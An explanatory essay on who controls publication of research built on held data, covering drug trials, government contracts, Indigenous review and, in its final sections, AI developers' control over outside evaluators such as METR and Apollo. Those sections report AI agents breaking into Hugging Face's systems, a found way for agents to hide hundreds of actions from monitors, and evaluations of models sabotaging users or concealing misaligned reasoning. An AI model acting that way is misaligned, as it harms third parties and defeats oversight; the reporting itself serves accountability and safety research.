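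The threat to withhold data is not always real, either. After the New Zealand Police gave up their veto, they said they would make almost anything available for research in the public interest. Where several holders have the data, researchers may be able to get them another way, though the economist cannot. After finding the state's process onerous, PACE, a Californian research centre, helped set up an alliance in which 93 school districts and charter school organisations share data on 1.4 million pupils.

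A government department that pays for private advice may reasonably keep it private. A deputy vice-chancellor of the University of Otago told Munro, in *Critical clauses*, that departments sometimes hire academics much as they would employees, to work on something internal. This becomes a problem if the department keeps control of the work and then presents it to the public as independent research.

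Negotiating such terms can take months. Munro also reports that Jennie Connor, a professor at Otago, won a ministry grant for a one-year project due to begin in July 2008. She and the ministry didn't sign a contract until the end of February 2009, because the ministry would not agree to let her team publish freely.

### What companies are advised to do

The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, has twice advised companies to take a narrower role. Its 2020 guidance, *Best Practices for Sharing Data with Academic Researchers*, favours academic independence over tightly controlled research, even though it came from a group of private companies. Its advice on what papers should leave out concerns people's privacy.

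In *Data Sharing for Research*, Swauger and Blumenthal (2023) advise companies to give researchers full control over where they publish and over all content "not directly relevant to the data". They say a company may, where appropriate, review the data before publication for privacy risks, accuracy and analytical limitations.

This is close to comment without refusal, but it leaves a gap, because nearly every finding in a paper built on a company's data is directly relevant to the data. Swauger and Blumenthal also don't settle what happens if the company thinks a result is inaccurate and the researcher disagrees, so a contract needs to add that the company's view on accuracy is advisory.

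They report that the benefits of sharing outweighed the risks in every company they interviewed. These companies had all chosen to share, so the finding is weak evidence about those that refuse. It does suggest that data holders benefit from sharing and have a reason to continue after an unwelcome paper.

### Indigenous review of research

Some Indigenous nations require binding review, and their case is stronger than that of the police or a school district. The best-known example of what they want to prevent is the case of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon. From 1990, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from tribal members, many of whom believed it was for diabetes research, though the consent form was broader. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's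 own account of its origins in the canyon. Members sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the blood.

An output checker would probably have passed the papers, since a result can harm a group without identifying anyone in it. A finding about inbreeding in a tribe of a few hundred people affects every member, including those who never gave blood.

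The Navajo Nation's research review board must approve researchers' manuscripts before publication, and it can withhold approval on grounds that go well beyond confidentiality. Supporters argue that the people described should have a say because they bear the consequences and may see mistakes that outsiders miss. They also point out that a self-governing nation is entitled to set terms for research on its own people. One of the four CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, published in 2019, is "authority to control."

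A right to comment without a right to refuse would do less to meet this concern. The police can answer a bad paper at a press conference, and newspapers will report what they say, but a small tribe may have no statistician or press office, and its reply may reach very few of the people who read the original claim. Researchers who have misused a community's trust also can't expect it to rely on their willingness to listen.

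Still, binding review of manuscripts wouldn't have solved the Havasupai's main problem. By the time there was a draft to review, the researchers would already have used the blood for purposes the donors hadn't understood. Requiring approval for each new use would have protected them earlier. A tribal government can also have interests of its own. If a study found that a clinic it ran was treating patients badly, its board would face the same temptation as the labour ministry, while the patients might want the finding published.

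A powerful institution can't easily use this argument to protect its reputation. The argument gives a say to the people whom research describes, and a ministry or police force usually holds records about other people. In the retraining study, those people are the factory workers who took the course, and if they had a vote on publication, many would presumably want others to know that the course had left them poorer. A study that evaluates an institution's work also describes the institution, which should have a chance to reply, but it has far better means of replying than the Havasupai did. In California, the department held its data on behalf of the state's pupils, and it used the terms of access to try to stop researchers from testifying for pupils who were suing it.

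## What happens to findings when an interested party can block them?

Most of the evidence on blocked findings comes from research that the interested party paid for, mainly drug trials and government-commissioned studies. A data holder instead lets outsiders study data it already has, and it is usually much harder to replace than a sponsor.

In drug trials, the sponsor often holds the data. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) examined 42 Danish trials and found that the company owned all the data in at least 19 of the 32 fully sponsored by industry. *An end to suppressing public health information* (Holman, 2008) argued that the objections to a sponsor's veto apply equally to the conditions government agencies attach to data access.

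Drug trials therefore show how blocking works, but they are a poor guide to how often data holders do it. A company can lose a product over one unfavorable trial result, while a statistical agency has little to lose from a paper about wages. Trials are also much easier to study, because researchers must submit a protocol, the written plan of the trial, to an ethics committee before they start, and the committee keeps it. Nobody keeps a similar archive of data use agreements.

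### How often sponsors have the right

Many protocols state who controls publication. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) counted these terms in Danish protocols from two periods and compared them in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a paper in the medical journal JAMA. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) counted them using the archives of six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada for *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*.

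| Trials approved | Study | Company-sponsored protocols | Protocols that constrained publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 | 40 (91%) |
| 2000–03 | Kasenda and colleagues | 417 that mentioned publication terms | 383 (92%) |
| 2004 | Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| 2012–13 | Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 32 | 29 (91%) |

The share barely changed in almost twenty years, but "constrained" can mean anything from a right to read the draft to a right to veto publication. In half of the 1994–95 protocols, the company either owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Kasenda and colleagues tried to separate vetoes from rights of review, but the wording was too ambiguous.

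The 2021 study has the clearest breakdown. The researchers had to comply with the company's comments in 13 of its 42 trials and could ignore them in 14. The company could delay publication in 21. None of the consent forms told patients about any of these terms, although a wish to help others is one of the main reasons people join trials.

Such terms are still in use. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, a 2026 protocol for a trial of donated disc tissue to treat back pain, bars investigators from publishing anything without the sponsor's written consent. The sponsor plans to publish within 12 months of the trial's end, but "may, in its sole discretion" decide whether to do so.

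Most American medical schools say they refuse terms like these. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the administrators who negotiate trial agreements at 122 schools, and 107 took part. As Psychiatric News reported in *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship*, more than 85% said their office would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. They were more divided on weaker forms of control. Half would let the sponsor write the first draft, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses, with another 29% unsure. These answers describe policy, and nobody checked them against the contracts the schools had signed.

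People who study these restrictions have also faced obstacles. Gøtzsche's team used Danish protocols because it couldn't access British ones, and The BMJ reported that the team's members were later formally accused of scientific misconduct. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents they studied, so they couldn't publish detailed examples of the clauses.

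### Do sponsors use it?

Kasenda and colleagues checked which trials reached a journal. Researchers published 240 of the 393 trials in which a company could review or refuse the manuscript (61%), and 28 of the 39 trials without any constraint (72%). Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask researchers whether a company had interfered, so these figures don't show whether any company used its right to block publication.

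This gap is weak evidence that companies were blocking results. Only 39 trials were unconstrained, so it could easily be due to chance. Academics rather than companies sponsored 25 of those 39, so the unconstrained trials probably differed in other ways too. The remaining 215 trials, whose protocols either didn't mention publication terms or left them to a separate document, had the lowest rate, at 56%.

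Readers seldom find out that a company had this right. Of the 240 published trials with a constraint, 177 articles did not mention it and 18 gave the impression that there was none. A company may not need a veto if its staff help write the paper. Company employees co-authored 77% of the articles about company-sponsored trials. In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) looked at 200 fully industry-funded trials and found that companies often analysed the data without academics. Most of the lead academic authors they surveyed thought the collaboration was beneficial, though some reported a loss of academic freedom.

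Surveys of public health researchers come closer to showing whether funders actually use such clauses. *Suppression clauses in university health research* (Kypri, 2015) describes one that Yazahmeidi and Holman conducted in Australia in 2006. Of 302 academics, 21% said that in the previous five and a half years a government funder had used a contract clause to sanitise, delay or prohibit their findings. The most common reason they gave was that the work had drawn attention to failings in health services. But only 46% of those invited replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so.

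For *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers about 208 individual published trials on diet, exercise, smoking, sexual health and drug or alcohol use, and 104 replied. Of the 98 who answered the questions on suppression, 18 reported at least one attempt by a funder. Nine said the funder had been reluctant to publish because the results were unfavourable. The true share of trials with a suppression attempt could be anywhere from 9% to 59%, depending on what happened to those who didn't reply.

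The survey covered only published trials, so it missed every study that a funder had blocked completely. On the other hand, it counted funders that had shown "a little" reluctance, which may have meant only an awkward meeting.

No one with industry funding reported any suppression, even though companies often have the right to block publication. Perhaps few companies had paid for trials of this kind, or perhaps the trials they blocked never entered the sample. Government agencies whose main business isn't research had the highest rate of reported attempts at suppression (nine researchers, 28%), but the numbers are too small to show that these agencies behave worse than other funders.

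### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

In 1987 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to test a company's brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone, against three cheaper versions. The contract specified the design in detail and barred her from publishing the results without the company's permission (Metcalf 1998, *Research Ownership, Communication of Results, and Threats to Objectivity in Client-Driven Research*).

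The 22 people who completed the study each took all four preparations, in random order. The four were bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbed them in much the same way, so patients who paid more for the company's brand got no obvious benefit. Dong submitted the results in 1990.

The company spent four years trying to discredit the study. JAMA nevertheless scheduled the article for publication in 1995. Dong had to withdraw it twelve days before it was due to appear because the company invoked the confidentiality clause. The company also published its own interpretation of her data, without acknowledging her study, in a journal it partly supported.

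Newspapers reported the story in April 1996. The bad publicity pressured the company into dropping its objections, and JAMA published the article in 1997, seven years after Dong finished the work.

If the company believed the study was flawed, it could have let JAMA print the article and then published its criticisms. Instead, doctors could read the company's interpretation before they could read the study. Metcalf calls the case extreme, and a sponsor rarely does all of this to one paper. But the company needed only an ordinary clause to do it, which Dong had signed before anyone knew the results.

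### James Kahn and the AIDS vaccine

James Kahn, at the same university, led a trial of Remune, an experimental AIDS vaccine made by the company Immune Response. The results were negative. The company wanted to insert its own statistical analyses into the manuscript, and the researchers refused. It then demanded that they not publish and withheld some of the data to make the paper harder to publish.

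The researchers published anyway. In September 2000 the company filed a $7 million legal action against the university. The dispute ended only after the university filed a counterclaim, arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish.

Kahn was in a stronger position than Dong because his university had a contract that seemed to support him, but the company still had the missing data. This part of the case applies most directly to data holders, who can withhold data even if they have no power over the text. A ministry with only a right to comment on a draft could still refuse to supply the last year of records, and the economist would have to publish a weaker paper or wait.

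### When the client is a government

Metcalf, who worked at Mathematica Policy Research, a firm that evaluates public programmes, thought most American federal agencies treated researchers well. The agencies had a lot of control over when a report came out but little over what eventually came out, because after a contract ended anyone, including the firm that had written the report, could request it under freedom of information law.

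In 1976 the firm surveyed people on a temporary unemployment scheme and found that 55% of them had worked for schools. Most of these had gone back to their old jobs afterwards. Congressional staff called the firm's conclusion about seasonal workers "irresponsible". Soon afterwards, the scheme excluded school employees who could expect to return to work. By the time the public could read the report, its most awkward findings described rules that no longer existed. The evidence may well have improved the policy, but voters didn't have it during the debate.

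An agency can also pressure researchers over which analysis they report. In a 1993 study of school lunches, the firm had to adjust for differences between children who ate the lunches and children who didn't. After the adjustment, most of the nutritional benefits disappeared but the extra fat remained. Staff at the Department of Agriculture wanted the firm to report only the unadjusted comparisons. They later wrote an assessment, meant to influence the firm's chances of winning future contracts, that criticised it for revealing the adjusted comparisons to senior officials.

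The same department went further with a study of its food programme for mothers and young children. Before publishing the report in 1986, it replaced the contractor's summaries with a "compendium of results" written by its own staff. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, called the substitute misleading. The department then promised to state any objections in a covering letter and leave the text alone.

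Australian governments have often reserved wider powers. In *Government-funded Health Research Contracts in Australia*, Ries and Kypri (2018) examined the contracts for 35 research projects. Every contract contained at least one clause that gave the government control over publication, ownership of the work, or termination without cause. One required researchers to change or delete anything the government reasonably believed would "harm, prejudice or in any other way injure" its interests, which would cover almost any unfavourable result.

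Funders sometimes drop these clauses if researchers object. Kypri won a grant of under $50,000 in 2012 to test a hospital programme for problem drinkers. The draft contract required the funder's written approval for any publication. When he protested, the funder told him that this was the standard contract, that nobody had complained before, and that he could give up the grant. His university's lawyers called the draft "a nice clear contract". Months later the funder accepted 28 days' notice instead. Kypri could hold out because nobody's salary depended on the money.

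### What selective publication does to the evidence

Suppose researchers finish 200 evaluations of schemes like the ministry's, 60 with unfavourable results and 140 with favourable ones. The true share of unfavourable results is therefore 30%. Data holders block half of the unfavourable evaluations, and researchers abandon 7 of the favourable ones for reasons unrelated to the findings, such as a change of job.

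Readers then see 163 reports, of which only 30 (18%) are unfavourable, although each report may be accurate. Of the 37 missing evaluations, 30 (81%) are unfavourable. If readers knew that a particular evaluation had taken place but was never published, they would have good reason to suspect a bad result.

The size of the distortion depends on how many unfavourable evaluations the data holders block:

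| Unfavourable evaluations blocked | Unfavourable reports among those published | Unfavourable results among those missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (6) | 54 of 187 (29%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| 25% (15) | 45 of 178 (25%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| 50% (30) | 30 of 163 (18%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| 75% (45) | 15 of 148 (10%) | 45 of 52 (87%) |
| 100% (60) | 0 of 133 (0%) | 60 of 67 (90%) |

Occasional blocking distorts the overall picture only slightly, though it may matter a great deal to the people affected by those six schemes. The bigger problem is that readers can't tell which row applies. If 18% of published reports are unfavourable, the schemes may fail that rarely, or they may fail much more often while data holders block half the unfavourable reports.

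Just knowing that 200 evaluations took place would help readers, because they could work out that the true share of bad results lies between 15% (if all 37 missing results were favourable) and about 34% (if all were unfavourable). A public register of studies could supply the total, but a silent exit, in which a participant leaves a study without the public learning that it took part, would conceal it.

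A missing study is much weaker evidence that someone blocked it where studies often go missing for innocent reasons. Kasenda and colleagues found no full journal article for 40% of the trials they studied. *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials*, which draws on the experience of cancer researchers, lists practical obstacles, a lack of resources, limited motivation and poor collaboration. A British inquiry led by Sir Stephen Sedley, a former judge, found that government departments had deliberately held back some embarrassing research but had lost track of other studies they had paid for.

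Suppose data holders still block 30 of the unfavourable evaluations, but 40% of the remaining evaluations, favourable or not, also go unpublished for innocent reasons. Readers now see 18 unfavourable reports out of 102, which is still 18%. But only 42 of the 98 missing evaluations are unfavourable, or 43%, not far above the true rate of 30%. The published evidence is as misleading as before, but the missing evaluations look much less suspicious.

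### Self-censorship

A data holder can change what researchers write without blocking anything. An economist who uses a ministry's data, for example, may tone down her conclusion because she plans to apply again next year. Even a one in ten chance of a veto might be enough to persuade her, because she has spent two years on the paper and using a milder phrase is a small sacrifice. If every researcher makes the same choice, the ministry never has to use its veto, so its record of not blocking papers, like that of the New Zealand Police, doesn't prove that it tolerates unwelcome findings.

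Self-censorship can distort the evidence more than blocking does. Suppose 7 favourable evaluations out of the same 200 are again lost for innocent reasons. Data holders block nothing this time, but researchers soften 30 unfavourable evaluations until they read as favourable. Readers then see 30 unfavourable reports out of 193, or 16%. This is lower than when data holders blocked the same number, because each softened report also adds to the favourable count. A register wouldn't reveal the problem, because the only missing evaluations are the 7 that researchers dropped innocently.

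It is hard to measure how often people change their work to satisfy a funder. The surveys asked researchers what funders had done to them, so someone who had softened her own conclusion would truthfully have answered "nothing." Individual cases show that it does happen. *The Chilling Effect* describes how the administrators of POPLINE, a publicly funded database at Johns Hopkins University, removed "abortion" as a search term after their federal funders raised concerns.

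Some researchers have good reasons to resist. Metcalf argued that an evaluation firm expects to outlast any one administration and needs a reputation for objectivity to win work from the next, so it can accept some short-term damage. He also noticed that firms and their clients increasingly agreed on methods in advance, sometimes down to the layout of the tables. This gives the client less room to object to bad results, but makes it harder for researchers to follow up unexpected ones. A firm with many clients is better able to risk angering one of them than an academic whose next three papers all depend on records from the same ministry.

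## How much control do AI developers have over what evaluators publish?

By late 2026, AI developers had mostly stopped claiming a right to veto the conclusions of established evaluators, but they usually kept the right to remove evidence from the published reports. Evaluators are the outside people and organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices. They are closer to an academic who depends on one ministry than to a firm with many clients, because only a few companies build the most capable models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews theirs.

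Most of the agreements described here involve METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. However, AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units they use to measure usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also uses these for its own research and engineering, so a dispute with a developer could disrupt that work as well as an evaluation report.

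METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model, because the projects were informal pilots or research collaborations and didn't provide meaningful oversight.

### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

METR published assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and of a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both. Lawyers might reasonably check for trade secrets, but a communications team normally protects a company's reputation.

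In a footnote to the November report, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that its staff would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions about risk alone. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or soften its tone because of the review. But it also says OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

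That right could have covered, for example, METR's calculation of how capable OpenAI's models might become. METR estimated that the model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. It projected that by April 2026 this figure might rise to 13 hours and 25 minutes for OpenAI's models in the worst case. It adopted a cautious ceiling of 20 hours, which it still considered too low to pose the dangers it was studying.

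The projection depended partly on how long OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model before releasing this one. METR assumed 60 days. OpenAI later gave it confidential information about this, and METR says it still believes the 20-hour ceiling is justified. Readers can't check this. If the information had shown that the ceiling was too low, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that.

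OpenAI had much less power over the test scores. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access the public now has, and others could run similar tests on the released model. OpenAI's right to block publication was therefore strongest for findings that nobody else could check.

OpenAI also supplied some of the evidence. METR could query the model through an interface and read its reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers, but it didn't receive the weights. For other questions it relied on OpenAI's assurances, for example that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not verify these assurances. It first received access on 4 November, learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected its results, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

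OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for inviting outsiders, including that they protect against blind spots and increase transparency. Evaluators can report blind spots privately, but transparency requires publication, so a developer's right to block conclusions weakens only the benefit to the public.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

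Anthropic publishes redacted versions of its reports on the risks of its own models, and shows METR more than it publishes. METR then publishes a review of each report's argument and redactions.

The first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model works against the people using it. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions justified them on balance, and that the public version of the report indicated the redactions accurately. Both the report and the review went through several revisions during the process.

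METR had the unredacted text of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its March 2026 review. METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. It also tried to mark where its conclusions drew on evidence the public couldn't see.

In a redaction statement, someone who has read the redacted text tells readers whether it matters. This is far more useful than a redaction with no explanation. But an evaluator's approval of redactions is only convincing if it could have published its disapproval just as easily, and an evaluator that wants to see the developer's next report has a reason not to publish small disagreements.

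### The *Frontier Risk Report*

METR gave the companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 no right to approve the text. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication and could redact non-public information. A week is enough time to find a trade secret or a factual mistake without delaying the report for long.

The companies also had a right of silent exit, which let them leave the study without the public being told. If five developers join a study and one leaves because its results look bad, readers see a report on four companies and have no reason to ask about a fifth. If a company may leave after it has seen a draft, silent exit protects it as much as a right of refusal would, at least for findings about itself. Companies may be more willing to join on these terms, and a study of four developers is better than none. But the public can't treat the companies'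 participation as evidence that they are open to scrutiny, because it never learns how many left.

METR also admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims. So the absence of company approval didn't remove every influence on the text.

### Two investigations at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents powered by OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. Reuters reports that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after telling OpenAI that there were gaps.

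OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, although they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. In the earlier Codex-Max report, METR had said that the report's tone hadn't changed. Tone matters in an accident investigation because "OpenAI did not supply all the transcripts at first" and "OpenAI withheld transcripts" might describe the same event but leave readers with different opinions of the company.

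METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. This is unusually direct evidence of self-censorship because it comes from the evaluators themselves. Their motive was public-spirited, since a harsher report might have meant no outside investigation of the next incident, but the same reasoning would apply to every later investigation.

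METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for another project at OpenAI, a review of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The review ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each group sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

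OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. The researchers said they expected more transparency in future.

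There was good reason to hold back part of the report, because the researchers had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and publishing working instructions before OpenAI fixed the problem would have been irresponsible. But saying that the report had been redacted would not have helped an attacker, so this doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't say it.

### The September pledges and the October talks

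On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators too, and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

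Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, was pleased. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, warned that the effect would depend heavily on how the companies carried out their promises. Embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

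On 13 October, Reuters reported that in contract talks with evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. One person said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

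The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's response confirms their account for firms new to the work. Anthropic said the description was not accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and to approve them.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This does not specify who decides what is confidential.

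Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluation firm could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. How much control such a clause gives the developer depends on what "confidential" means. The clause is ordinary if the term covers only a list of trade secrets, but if it covers anything the evaluator learned inside the company, the developer can block publication of almost every finding that an outsider couldn't have reached.

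Developers also have leverage over evaluators that doesn't depend on contract terms. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return. By then, more than 200 researchers had called in a public letter for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

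### Anthropic's three tiers

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

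Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture as examples of these categories. METR isn't supposed to see most of that anyway, so readers should lose little when it is redacted. They would lose much more if the categories also included training methods and the amount of computing power used, which Anthropic describes in the same announcement as commercially sensitive.

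METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier. It had already published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

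Anthropic can refuse to let a new evaluator publish its first report, and will decide after reading it whether to offer better terms. The evaluator therefore has a reason to soften its wording, like the economist who will need the ministry's records again. Anthropic's announcement of SecureBio's review gives SecureBio some protection, because people will know if the review never appears. A new evaluator whose work Anthropic hasn't announced would not have that protection.

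### What Anthropic removed in November

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. They came from a separate project that had begun well before the embedded arrangement. Their terms were looser for Anthropic, which could redact "any non-public information" rather than only information in narrow categories.

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw information on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and that it interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

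METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

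Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* treats the apparent absence of bottlenecks as one of the report's central conclusions. METR did publish that it had seen no evidence of significant obstacles to progress over the next 12 months, but added that it wasn't confident about this and had changed its understanding several times during the assessment. Readers can't examine what changed METR's mind, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

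The companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that Anthropic allowed some unwelcome findings to be published. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied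 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

Anthropic could presumably have removed the 1.97, because it came from non-public figures. It didn't, which is evidence in its favour. However, the company was preparing to go public later that month, and some investors may have been glad to hear that its models were improving so quickly. The finding hurt Anthropic's reputation for candour more than its business, so the decision to leave it in doesn't show how the company would treat a finding that damaged both.

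METR's inquiry into this year's hacking incidents involving AI agents may be a harder test of its freedom to publish, because investors are unlikely to welcome details of how a company's agents broke into someone else's systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described the inquiry on 8 November as separate from the report on acceleration.

### OpenAI's four assessors

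On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the project, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

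METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire would study what happens inside models as they train. Apollo would examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice.

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the pilot.

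Few of the other agreements exclude the company's reputation as a ground so explicitly. But an unfavourable finding may also rest on confidential evidence. Suppose Apollo finds that a training method has taught a model to conceal its mistakes. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the description of the method, which might be a real trade secret. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that the evidence was missing, but other researchers would be unable to tell whether the training method or something else had caused the concealment.

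The rule on interviews gives OpenAI more control. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

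This rule stops Apollo from publishing hearsay from an engineer who may be mistaken, but a company could also use it to hide the episode. Apollo may also speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. The engineer would therefore have to let her employer know that she wanted to talk.

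Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting official statements about things they learned informally.

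Apollo's access covers agreed claims and particular models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. These limits affect what the public can read as much as any redaction does. If Apollo never sees a relevant Slack message, OpenAI has nothing to redact, and no redaction statement will mention the message. Apollo can at least list the questions it couldn't assess.

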